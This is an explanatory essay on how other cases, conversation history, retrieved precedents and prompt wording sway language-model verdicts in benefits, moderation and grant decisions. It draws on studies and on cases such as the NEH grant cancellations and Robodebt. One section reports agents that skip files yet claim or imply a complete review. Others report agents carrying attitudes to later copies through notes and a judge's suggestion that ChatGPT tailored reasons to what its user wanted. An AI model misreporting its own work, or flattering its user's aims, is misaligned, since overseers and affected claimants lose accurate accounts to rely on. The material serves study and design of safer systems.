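The other items in a prompt can affect a verdict through their text or through the verdicts the model has already given them. To separate these effects, Xie and Alanwar stopped a model just before it wrote its verdict on one item, replaced part of what came before, and checked which verdict it would then give. Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from a different batch changed 7 to 23% of decisions, and replacing only the texts changed 9 to 26%. Hiding the earlier verdicts, which can also influence later ones in a long conversation,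 would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

Decisions were most stable for the item listed first. Reordering the other items changed 4% of decisions in that position, compared with about 10 to 12% in the other positions tested. When the model decides the first item, it has read all 25 but has not yet written any verdicts. But an office can put everyone first only by running a separate prompt for each person.

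### Why small shifts change so many decisions

Even if the other files in a batch shift a model's assessments only slightly, they can change a large number of verdicts. Suppose a model in effect gives each file a score and exempts everyone above the average. The scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the other files in the batch randomly raise or lower each score with a standard deviation of 2 points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the batch contributes 4 out of 400, or 1%, of the variance in scores.

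If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of decisions that differ between two random batches is

F = arccos(1 − D) / π ≈ √(2D) / π

where D is the batch's share of the variance. When D is 1%, 4.5% of decisions change, which would be 45,000 in a million. When D is 10%, 14.4% change. The square root appears because a decision changes only if the file is close enough to the cut-off for the shift to carry it across. The number of files within reach grows with the size of the shift, which is the square root of its variance.

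The loss in AUROC, by contrast, grows roughly in proportion to D itself. If D is 1%, an ordinary validation would hardly detect the loss, even though 4.5% of people would get a different answer. In the five smaller models, D was between 6% and 24% on harm and grading. The formula simplifies by assuming that batches affect every item equally, but Xie and Alanwar found that their threshold model predicted most patterns in the data to within about one percentage point.

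It also helps explain why changing the batch has little effect on easy tasks. With star ratings, a new batch changed only 2.9 to 3.9% of decisions. The models changed the exact rating of 16 to 21% of reviews, but mostly between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the cut-off, such as four and five stars. Few reviews were near the line between three and four stars.

A Medicaid renewal with payroll records showing 120 hours of work is probably like a star rating. The file of the woman with periodic paralysis is not, because its coded records support refusal while the doctor's page supports exemption. So batching would be most likely to affect the people whose cases most need careful reading.

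An operator can't rely on the model's confidence to tell these files apart. The smaller models' judgments changed between batches 14 to 38% of the time for items they were unsure about when judging them alone, but still changed 6 to 21% of the time on harm and grading for items they were sure about.

### Voting and smaller batches

One remedy is to run each batch several times in different orders and take the majority verdict. Xie and Alanwar tested this on the five smaller models. They randomly divided the items into batches twice, ran each batch in up to nine orders, and counted how many majority verdicts differed between the two divisions. With three orders, 71 to 76% of the original changes remained, compared with 60 to 69% with five and 52 to 60% with nine. For GLM-4-9B on harmful comments, for example, the share of decisions that changed fell from 18.0% to 9.7% with nine orders.

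Voting over orders makes slow progress for two reasons. First, it doesn't change which cases share the prompt, so that part of the effect remains however many times the operator repeats the batch. Second, the number of changed decisions falls only with the square root of the variance, so cutting the variance to a ninth still leaves about a third of them. A majority vote leaves more, because it counts a narrow exemption the same as a clear one. In Xie and Alanwar's model, nine votes would leave 42 to 45% of the changes even if the choice of neighbours had no effect.

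Voting also uses up the savings from batching. In the earlier cost example, running a 25-case batch in three orders takes 1,320 tokens per case, nearly as many as the 1,400 for a separate prompt at full price. Running it in nine orders takes 3,960.

Taking a majority vote over several batches, with new neighbours each time, evens out the influence of particular neighbours. But after fifteen random batches, the majority verdict still differed from the verdict the model gave when it saw the item alone on 8.4 to 17.8% of items, compared with 10.9 to 19.8% after one batch. The models consistently judged some items differently when they were batched, and averaging over more batches would not change that.

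The single-item verdict isn't necessarily right. Where it differed from the majority of fifteen batches, the human label agreed with the majority more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of model and task. The better argument for judging each case alone is that the verdict then depends on the rules and the person's own file. If the verdict is wrong, the agency can look for the reason there, and the person can contest it without knowing anything about the other 24 people in the batch.

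Smaller batches help only modestly. With five items per prompt, 9 to 16% of decisions on harm and grading differed from those made when each item had its own prompt, compared with 12 to 23% with fifty items.

### Keeping cases apart

For most agencies, the simplest solution is one case per prompt with stored instructions. Xie and Alanwar give a formula for the extra cost per case compared with a full-price batch:

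(c − 1/k) × S

Here S is the length of the instructions in tokens, k is the number of cases in a batch, and c is the price of a stored token as a fraction of the normal price. With 1,000 tokens of instructions, batches of 25 and stored tokens at a tenth of the normal price, the extra cost per case is equivalent to 60 tokens at the normal price. For 36 million Medicaid checks a year, that is 2.16 billion tokens, or $2,160 at a dollar per million. With a model ten times as expensive, it would be $21,600, still very little for a programme of that size.

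Providers can reuse only the unchanged beginning of a prompt, so everything the cases share, including the request for a verdict, must come before the case itself. Anthropic and OpenAI also store a beginning only if it reaches a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model. Instructions of 1,000 tokens might be too short for some models, but an agency could lengthen them with fuller legal definitions or worked examples.

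Operators can also save money by asking several questions about one person in a single prompt. This doesn't mix people's files, but it can affect accuracy. Pipal and colleagues found that all but one of their models stayed within 2.2 points of their usual accuracy with up to ten questions. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models check written answers against a list of criteria, and checking the whole list at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller of their two models also became more likely to say that a criterion was met, especially for criteria in the first part of the list. An agency should also test for these effects before it asks about every ground for exemption at once.

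A more technical option keeps the cases in one prompt but stops the model from connecting them. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens as they process each new one, and an attention mask controls which earlier tokens are available. With a suitable mask, the model can use the shared instructions and the woman's file when it processes her case and writes the verdict, but not anyone else's file. The model also tracks each token's position in the prompt, so the software has to number every case as if it came directly after the instructions, and the labels must not reveal the order either.

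If all of this is done properly, the verdicts are separable by design. But some masks separate only the items and let the model draw on all of them when it writes its answers, which would bring the problem back. To use a mask, an agency needs control over the software that runs the model, so this option mainly suits agencies that run open models on their own computers. Researchers have also proposed training models to be less sensitive to order, which would reduce the effect without ruling it out.

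Batching may be sensible where the items are short and clear, as many social media posts are, provided the operator checks how it affects individual verdicts. The operator can take a sample, run each case alone, run the sample in two different random batchings, and count how many decisions differ. Another run with only the labels changed shows how many differ for trivial reasons. The operator doesn't need to know the right answers to do any of this. In the cost example, all four runs on 2,000 files would use about 5.4 million tokens, or roughly $5 at a dollar per million.

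The check is especially important because Xie and Alanwar's main study included none of the most capable commercial models. They did see the effect in one closed model, Jev 1.13, which moderated Chinese comments. Putting 16 comments in a request changed about 10% of its decisions, while rerunning the same batches changed under 2%. Frontier models may well be more consistent, but a high-volume system won't necessarily use one. Anthropic's moderation guide recommends a smaller model for operators worried about cost.

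## Working through a long queue

Even if an agent opens files one at a time, earlier cases can affect its verdict when it keeps one conversation open or carries notes from case to case. By the time it reaches the woman with periodic paralysis, its context may contain hundreds of earlier verdicts, a selection of similar past cases, or advice it wrote for itself the day before.

### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

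The accumulated verdict effect is the influence of a model's earlier answers on its next one. Temkit, who calls it the accumulated message effect, measured it in 84,088 calls to twelve models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items, such as whether a forum comment was appropriate or a piece of code was ready for use. They judged each item with no earlier questions in the conversation, and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 questions with the answers already filled in. Those answers were 90% "no" in some conversations, 90% "yes" in others, and evenly split in the rest.

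Although the average shift was about five percentage points, the model's most common answer changed in 15.3% of comparisons. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, since the models' answers varied slightly even in clean conversations. The effect was larger for items on which a model's answers had varied in the clean conversation (d = 0.36) than for items it always answered the same way (d = 0.15). Histories that were mostly "no" had about one and a half times the effect of histories that were mostly "yes".

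Temkit concludes that models drift towards their earlier answers, but the published figures show them shifting towards "yes" whether those answers were mostly yes, mostly no or balanced. "Yes" became 5 points more likely after mostly-yes histories, while "no" became 11 points less likely after mostly-no histories and 10 points less likely after balanced ones. In the most extreme examples, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments every time when the conversation contained no earlier verdicts, and approved them every time after ten mostly negative verdicts. The asylum judges who tended to go against their previous ruling therefore contrast less clearly with the models. An agency should rely on the size of the effect more than its direction, and test whether a long conversation makes its own model stricter or more lenient.

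Five earlier verdicts had about the same effect as fifty, whereas a tired official should get worse as the day goes on. The models seem to react to the kind of conversation they are in. Most of the shift came from having verdicts in the earlier turns. When Temkit replaced 50 earlier verdicts with trivia questions, the shift on code reviews fell from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 in Llama 3.2 3B.

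The effect may not level off completely. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probability of a "yes" kept rising between 5 and 50 turns, by 4 points after mostly-no histories and 13 after mostly-yes ones. Temkit did not test histories longer than 50 turns, and a benefits agent can decide that many cases in a short morning.

Another experiment put five mostly negative verdicts at the start or end of a balanced history, or spread them through it. The shift was 36 to 39 points in all three arrangements. A history with no bias had shifted the same two models by 30 and 45 points, so the five verdicts may have added nothing. Temkit infers instead that five biased verdicts are enough to cause the shift in any position.

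The evidence is weakest for content moderation, where the 95% interval for d runs from −0.23 to +0.01 and so includes zero. Temkit's software also couldn't find a clear yes or no in 7% of all answers. Depending on what those answers would have been, the overall effect size could be between 0.03 and 0.32.

### Past cases as precedents

Some systems deliberately search old decisions for similar cases and put them in the prompt beside the written policy. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested whether models respond to the facts of those cases or to their recorded outcomes. They wrote refund, warranty and claim requests under nine paraphrased public policies, such as Airbnb's, and kept 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They then paired each request with three past cases that were near-copies of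 it.

One guest asked for a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. When shown no past cases, DeepSeek approved the request in three of six runs. When the request appeared next to three weaker complaints marked "deny", DeepSeek never approved it. When the same three complaints were marked "approve", it approved the request every time.

The table shows how approval rates changed, in percentage points, when the researchers switched the recorded outcomes from "deny" to "approve", and when they replaced weak past cases with strong ones without showing any outcomes.

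| Model | Outcomes switched to "approve" | Stronger past cases, no outcomes shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not detected) | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not detected) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not detected) | −27.2 |

The larger Claude and GPT models did not follow the recorded outcomes, but the facts influenced every model. Having only ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience compared with having no running water. Similarly, the woman's attacks may look mild if the program retrieves the files of people who can never walk, even though the legal test does not compare her with them.

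Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the effect of the outcomes from 39 points to 22. Even accurate precedents did not always help. When given correctly labelled cases from the store, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with human annotators 20 points less often than when given no past cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 15 points less often. Yao and colleagues chose close calls, and the policy did not directly settle most of those the annotators judged, so these effects would probably be smaller for an ordinary mix of claims.

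Following precedent can still be fair, because people with similar claims should get similar answers. In one legal theory that Yao and colleagues cite, a past decision binds a later case that is at least as strong for the side that won. Suppose a hearing officer exempted a man with the same disorder and one attack a week. The woman has two or three, so her claim is at least as strong on that point, and the agency would need a good reason to refuse her. An earlier refusal of someone with one attack a year would not bind her case, because her claim is stronger.

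A past case contaminates the decision if it influences the verdict without that kind of justification. Perhaps nobody checked whether its outcome was right, or the new file lacks the fact that decided it, or it is in the context only because it came earlier in the queue. An agency that wants to use precedents could have lawyers approve a fixed set, with reasons for each, and apply that set to everyone. The precedents would then work like part of the rules, and a claimant could read them and argue that her case is different.

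A store that fills with the agent's own verdicts is much riskier. When Yao and colleagues reversed every outcome in their store, DeepSeek's decisions moved 25 points towards the wrong outcomes. The closest match to the woman's renewal is likely to be her own file from six months earlier. If the agent wrongly refused her then, it could retrieve that refusal as the most relevant precedent.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing an earlier result for an item affects a model's judgment of it. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers chose at random from below the pass mark. With these prompts, seven of the models gave lower scores on average. The pass rate fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5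 and 14 for GPT-4.1, but did not clearly change for Llama 3.3 70B. In a separate test on company data, wrong earlier labels prevented 48% of error corrections and reversed about 10% of correct judgments. A warning to disregard the earlier result did not reduce the overall effect on scores.

Real earlier scores often carry some information, and nobody told the models that these scores were random. But a renewal or an appeal is supposed to give the person a fresh look, which is hard when the old verdict is at the top of the file.

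### Errors that lead to more errors

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, its chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. That chance falls to one half after

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps, which is about 69 steps if p is 0.99 and 693 if p is 0.999. This matters within a single file if the agent has to add up six months of payroll entries. In a queue of separate files, one mistake need not spoil the next verdict, so an agent with a constant accuracy of 99% would get about one file in a hundred wrong from beginning to end.

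But accuracy may not stay constant. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet by step 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual steps kept falling as the runs went on.

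To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at step 100, while smaller ones had become less accurate. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell in models of every size. Models learn to produce likely continuations of text, so a history full of mistakes may make another mistake more likely.

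Qwen3 models in reasoning mode did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, which may explain the difference. For models without a reasoning mode, keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped. Asking models to recheck their work helped somewhat at first, but it used up the context sooner and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors.

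It is unclear how far this applies to judgments. A wrong running total is a different kind of mistake from a wrong refusal, and the histories in Temkit's main experiment contained only correct verdicts. Someone could test this by filling a conversation with wrongful refusals and checking whether the agent becomes more likely to refuse the next eligible claimant.

A follow-up paper, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), separated the kinds of error that occur late in a run. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed 400 records one after another with its reasoning mode off. For each record, it had to copy a code, add two numbers, keep a count, and say whether the code had appeared before. Errors in copying and adding did not clearly increase during the run. But the model wrongly called a new record a duplicate once in 3,860 chances before step 200, and 39 times in 3,740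 chances after. A benefits agent that made the same mistake could close someone's claim as a repeat of another person's.

The model's count was correct in all 20 runs until Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, and then it was wrong in every run. When the experimenter planted a wrong count in the history, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. A reminder of the true count before every record corrected the error within two steps. Ordinary software can supply exact counts and check for duplicates, so an agency doesn't need to rely on the model for either.

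### Skipping files and cutting reasoning short

An agent may also fail to read everything. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by giving them folders to review, such as a set of mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service. Each folder fitted within every model's context. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it, but the agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

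In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent either claimed to have reviewed everything or did not mention that its review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to delegate work to other agents improved coverage, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

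The agents in these tests could choose which files to open. Searching selectively can make sense when looking for a security flaw, but not when each file is a person's claim. *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) describes a smaller example, in which an agent had to find the three most expensive items in a shopping cart of 20. It answered after seeing about 13 of them, and gave the same wrong answer after the researchers' system corrected its plan.

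Agents that do open a file may reason less about it when other material came before it. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models the same hard mathematics and science questions alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, or after another question in the same conversation. The models nearly always wrote less reasoning, up to 74% less, when something else came first. In further tests with two of the models, reasoning became shorter still as the number of earlier turns grew.

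Shorter reasoning did not always mean much lower accuracy. When the science questions came second in a conversation, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74% less and lost only about one point of accuracy, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote 58% less and lost eight points. In tests with the Shakespeare passage, accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems.

The models mostly cut the checking they do after reaching a first answer. Rodionov and colleagues had Qwen3-32B continue reasoning that was almost complete. The model stopped within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time when the question stood alone, and 46% of the time when it followed a long irrelevant passage. It also gave the same reasoning its highest confidence rating 62% of the time without the passage and 90% with it. An operator who sends only low-confidence cases to staff might therefore send fewer cases late in a long conversation. Asking for maximum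 effort lengthened the reasoning a little in some models, but the gap between the two conditions remained.

The check after the first answer may decide the outcome for the woman with periodic paralysis. A model could reach "not exempt" from her 31 hours of work and her normal examination, and change that answer only if it reread the doctor's page. Exam questions are very different from benefit claims, though, so it would take an experiment on claims to show how often this happens.

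### Repetitive work and attitude

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, by Imas, Hall and Nguyen, looked for changes in attitude over 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent summarised a technical document. In half the sessions a manager quickly accepted the work, and in the other half the manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining why. Agents whose work was rejected then expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system on a political survey, by about 2 to 5% of the scale. Unequal pay, a rude manager and threats of replacement made little difference.

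In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for future copies of themselves. Copies that read notes from the harsher sessions also expressed less faith in the system, even though their own work was easy.

The cause here was repeated, unexplained rejection, which is different from a high volume of cases. The models may have been playing a frustrated worker, and Imas and colleagues found signs that some models recognised the experiment. They did not test whether the change in stated attitudes affected decisions about anyone else. The notes are the more practical concern for a benefits office, because an agent that writes "most of these medical letters are exaggerated" would pass that view on to every later case.

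### Keeping one case from affecting the next

Starting a fresh context for each case is the most reliable protection, and Temkit also recommends it. This removes earlier verdicts, accumulated errors and irrelevant text. It can also be cheaper than a long conversation, because the provider charges for the whole conversation again at each turn. In the earlier cost example, where stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, the fiftieth file in a conversation would cost as much as 2,460 tokens at the normal price, compared with 500 in a separate prompt. The program that runs the agent should open each file and log which pages it passed on, so that the agent doesn't choose which pages to read and its own report isn't the only record of what it was given.

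If an operator has to keep the conversation open, mixing likely approvals with likely refusals is better than sorting them, but the evidence that it helps is thin. Temkit had three models judge 21 items in one conversation. When the items ran from clearly good to clearly bad, "no" answers became more common later in the queue, as they would have with a perfect judge. Mixing the items removed this trend, but the answers differed more on average from those in clean conversations than they did in the sorted order. Mixing mainly prevents one kind of claimant from always coming late in the queue.

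The agent's memory also needs limits. Notes on procedure, such as where a county's payroll records are stored, are fairly safe if a person reviews them and every case gets the same version. Notes should not contain running approval rates, impressions of claimants or unverified outcomes. For a renewal, the program can pass on confirmed facts, such as a diagnosis and its date, and withhold the previous verdict until the model has given its own. A staff member could then look into any difference between the two verdicts.

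An agency can check for fading attention by placing the same 100 files early in the queue in one run and late in another, then comparing the written reasons. Length alone is a poor measure. If the typical explanation shrinks from 120 words to 70 but still cites four specific facts from the file, such as how often the attacks occur, the model has probably just become more concise. If it now cites only one fact and otherwise repeats the rules, the later files are probably getting less attention, and the agency should check whether their verdicts have changed too. When every case gets a fresh context, early and late copies should differ no more than two runs of the same prompt do. A larger difference would mean that something is still passing from case to case, or that the model or its instructions changed during the run.

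## Deciding what the system sees and asks about each person

A fresh context keeps other people's files out of a case, but the model still can't consider a page it was never given, or use one properly if the question doesn't allow an answer that reflects it. Before the woman with periodic paralysis came up for renewal, people who will probably never see her file chose which parts of it the software would pass on and wrote the question the model would answer.

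### From the front desk to the software

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how such choices moved away from the people who meet the public. One example is the Dutch student grants office, whose officials once had great freedom. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on. They gave one girl less than a boy would have got because she could sew her own clothes. After seeing a student arrive by car, the head of the department decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

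The office got its first computers in the mid-1960s, to store records and print decisions. A computer can print a standard decision only if the cases fall into standard categories, and the categories work only if everyone answers the same questions. Automating each step therefore led the office to formalise the step before it. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected.

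Bovens and Zouridis use Lipsky's term, street-level bureaucracy, for the old office and call the office of the 1980s a screen-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, students enter their own data, other agencies supply the rest, and nobody handles individual cases. Discretion has moved to the designers and legal staff who define vague terms, turn the law into decision trees and link one database to another. For example, the designers of the student grants system had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and a court later rejected their interpretation.

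The change had real benefits, since decisions no longer depended on things like whether an official saw someone arrive by car. But Bovens and Zouridis worried about "digital rigidity". Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Once cameras and a central collection agency took over, the fine depended only on the speed, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign. Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses, publication of the decision trees, and parliamentary review of the software, among other remedies. They also cited research that found officials made most of their errors when an expert system covered only part of a decision, because they relied on it too heavily for the rest.

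Language models are less rigid than decision trees in one respect, since they can read a doctor's letter that a tree has no field for. But a prompt will run even if nobody has defined its most important word, and the model will then apply a meaning that nobody chose or wrote down. This can't happen with a decision tree, because someone has to define every term before it will run.

### "At all"

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the American federal agency that funds humanities research, museums and archives. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two young members of President Trump's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), chose which grants to cancel. Neither had worked in government or administered grants before. Executive orders had required agencies to end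 support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), but did not define the term.

NEH staff had already rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for their connection with DEI and related subjects. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those rated N/A. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how he gave ChatGPT 1,162 grant descriptions and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The whole answer had to be under 120 characters and begin with "Yes." or "No.", followed by a brief explanation. Fox didn't define DEI, and testified that he didn't know how the model understood the term.

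The descriptions were short entries in a spreadsheet. Experts had reviewed the full applications before the NEH awarded the grants, but Fox and Cavanaugh never opened them.

One description came from the High Point Museum in North Carolina, which had a $349,000 grant to protect its collections by replacing its ageing heating and cooling system. ChatGPT answered yes, with the explanation that better preservation served "the goal of providing greater access to diverse audiences". Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*, counted eleven such projects in the spreadsheet, two of which ChatGPT flagged. The museum had already started the work and recovered about 70% of the award.

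Much of the trouble came from the wording of the question. "At all" set the lowest possible bar, and one can nearly always argue that a museum improving its building helps some visitor. The model classified a project to publish the surviving laws of ancient Rome as DEI because it would contribute to understanding Roman history and law. If Fox had defined DEI and asked whether promoting it was a project's main purpose, the same model would probably have flagged far fewer projects from the same descriptions.

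The answer format made things worse. Because a model writes one token at a time and ChatGPT had to begin with "Yes." or "No.", its explanation could not affect the answer. A version that reasons before replying might have considered the case first, but the explanation in the spreadsheet would still have been written to fit a verdict already given. The format also did not allow ChatGPT to answer that the description was too short to tell.

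Two grants for discussions with veterans show how an undefined word can lead to a distinction by race. ChatGPT flagged a project on the experiences of Chinese American veterans because the project would recognise their contributions. It answered "No" for a project with veterans and residents in West Texas, saying that the project "focuses on veterans".

### What the labels did

Fox then merged ChatGPT's positive answers with the grants that NEH staff had flagged. He marked every staff-flagged grant "Yes", although staff had rated some of them only medium or low. The merged list had 1,057 grants. Rogelberg gives that as the number ChatGPT flagged, but it includes the staff's flags.

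A grant that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had labeled as DEI still had about a nine in ten chance of cancellation. About 420 of the 1,477 grants eventually listed for cancellation were on neither DEI list. Fox and Cavanaugh treated these as wasteful by default because the previous administration had awarded them. Only about 40 grants from that period survived, including the papers of George Washington and the Einstein papers. Better labels alone would have saved few projects, because the people using them had already decided to cancel nearly everything.

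The termination letters went out under the name of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. On March 19, 2025, Fox emailed him and a colleague that staff had marked all the attached grants N/A and that "we flagged for DEI involvement upon review". The email, which became a court exhibit titled *NEH Grants* (Fox, 2026), didn't mention ChatGPT. McDonald later testified that he hadn't known it was used and that some of the explanations made no sense. At the time, he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling grants where the stated reason showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

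On May 7, 2026, a federal judge ruled against the government in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026). She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by punishing viewpoints, and equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants to cancel. She also held that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. The government had argued that any discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon answered that an AI system's classifications become the government's own when the government adopts them in its official actions. Neither Fox nor the government could name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and kept the grant.

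McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel, and supplied them. The record is inconclusive. ChatGPT answered "No" to nine of the eleven heating and cooling projects, and a literal reading of "at all" explains many of the stranger answers without ChatGPT tailoring them to what Fox wanted.

The ruling helps a benefits claimant less than it may seem to, because McMahon did not base her decision on the plaintiffs' additional complaint that the government gave no grant individual consideration. She ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices, but not to pay the money immediately. The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) reports that the NEH has begun to restore the grants.

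### An average in place of a fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm using simple arithmetic, without AI. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the earnings people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, which the tax records didn't show. When the two sources differed and the person couldn't supply better evidence, the system divided the income evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's earnings for each one.

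Here is how that could create a debt, with simplified figures. A man is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year. He has no income, and correctly receives the full benefit. He then finds a job that pays $1,500 a fortnight and claims nothing for the other 13. His income for the year is $19,500, or an average of $750 a fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100. On the average, he should have received $325 less in each fortnight on benefits:

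13 × 0.5 × ($750 − $100) = $4,225

He owes nothing, because he earned nothing while he was on benefits. The annual figure and the division are both correct, but the scheme mistakenly used his earnings for the year to determine what he earned in each of these fortnights. This would not have harmed a person with steady wages, so the scheme was hardest on people with irregular work.

Robodebt also changed who had to find the evidence. Before the scheme, officials commonly asked the employer for details. Afterwards, people had to find payslips or bank statements that might be several years old, and if they didn't, the government used the averaged income figure. In a test case in November 2019, the government conceded that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some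 433,000 people. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

The woman with periodic paralysis could lose her cover through a similar substitution. If the system asks whether she can lift normal weights when a doctor examines her, the accurate answer is yes. But the state's test is whether her condition significantly impairs her ability to work, and that depends on how she is on the mornings when no doctor is there.

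### A doctor's signature in 1.2 seconds

A person's signature on a decision doesn't guarantee that they considered the case, though agencies and insurers often point to it in reply to such worries. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, signed refusals without reading the claims. Cigna's software compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of conditions for which the company would pay for the test or treatment. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the software passed the claim to a company doctor to refuse. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100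 hours in total.

Former employees told the reporters that doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the files. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common and fairly cheap procedures. It also said nobody was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment.

That reply is partly right. If a policy plainly doesn't cover a test for a given diagnosis, a longer look by a doctor may change nothing. But a patient who has already had the test still gets the bill, and the process gave the doctor no reason to notice when a patient's listed diagnosis was incomplete. With an average of 1.2 seconds, the doctors can't have been checking for exceptions, though the average doesn't show how many refusals were wrong.

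In both Fox's spreadsheet and Cigna's batches, the process was weak because the person who formally made the decision was shown only the system's conclusion. An operator who wants reviewers to influence decisions should show them the evidence before the recommendation, or at least beside it, and record how often they disagree. If a reviewer has signed 10,000 refusals without changing any, either the system is almost always right or the reviewer isn't checking the cases.

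### Paying for refusals

In January 2026, CMS started the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a trial that requires doctors to get approval before performing certain procedures in traditional Medicare. Traditional Medicare had previously required this approval, known as prior authorisation, for few services. The trial covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI and other software to review requests for treatments such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request.

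The companies earn a share of the spending their reviews prevent, adjusted for quality measures. This could affect a patient's case more than anything in the prompt. Each company must decide how much evidence is enough, what happens when a document is missing, and how hard its clinicians look for a reason to approve. Being stricter on any of these raises its income, at least until quality measures or appeals reduce it.

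Savings alone can't show whether the programme works, because refusing a necessary operation saves as much as refusing a useless one. CMS would learn more from how often companies reverse a refusal when the doctor resubmits the request with better records, how long patients wait in the meantime, and how many give up. Suppose a company refuses 1,000 requests, doctors resubmit 400, and the company approves 300 of those. That 75% reversal rate would suggest that many of the 600 requests that weren't resubmitted were justified too. Those requests may have been weaker on average, so CMS would have to examine a sample of them to know.

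### Distance from the person

The choices in these cases were made by people who never met anyone they affected. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which he ran at Yale in the early 1960s, are the best-known evidence that such distance matters. An experimenter told each participant to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram varied how close the two were, with 40 participants in each condition:

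| Where the other man was | Participants who went to the maximum |
|---|---|
| In another room, heard only pounding on the wall | 65% |
| In another room, audible through the wall | 62.5% |
| In the same room | 40% |
| In the same room, with the participant pressing his hand onto a plate | 30% |

In a later variation of Milgram's experiment, a second person operated the switch and the participant did only a supporting task. Thirty-seven of the 40 participants continued to the end. Of Milgram's conditions, this one is most like an office where one person prepares the data, another writes the prompt and a third signs the letters.

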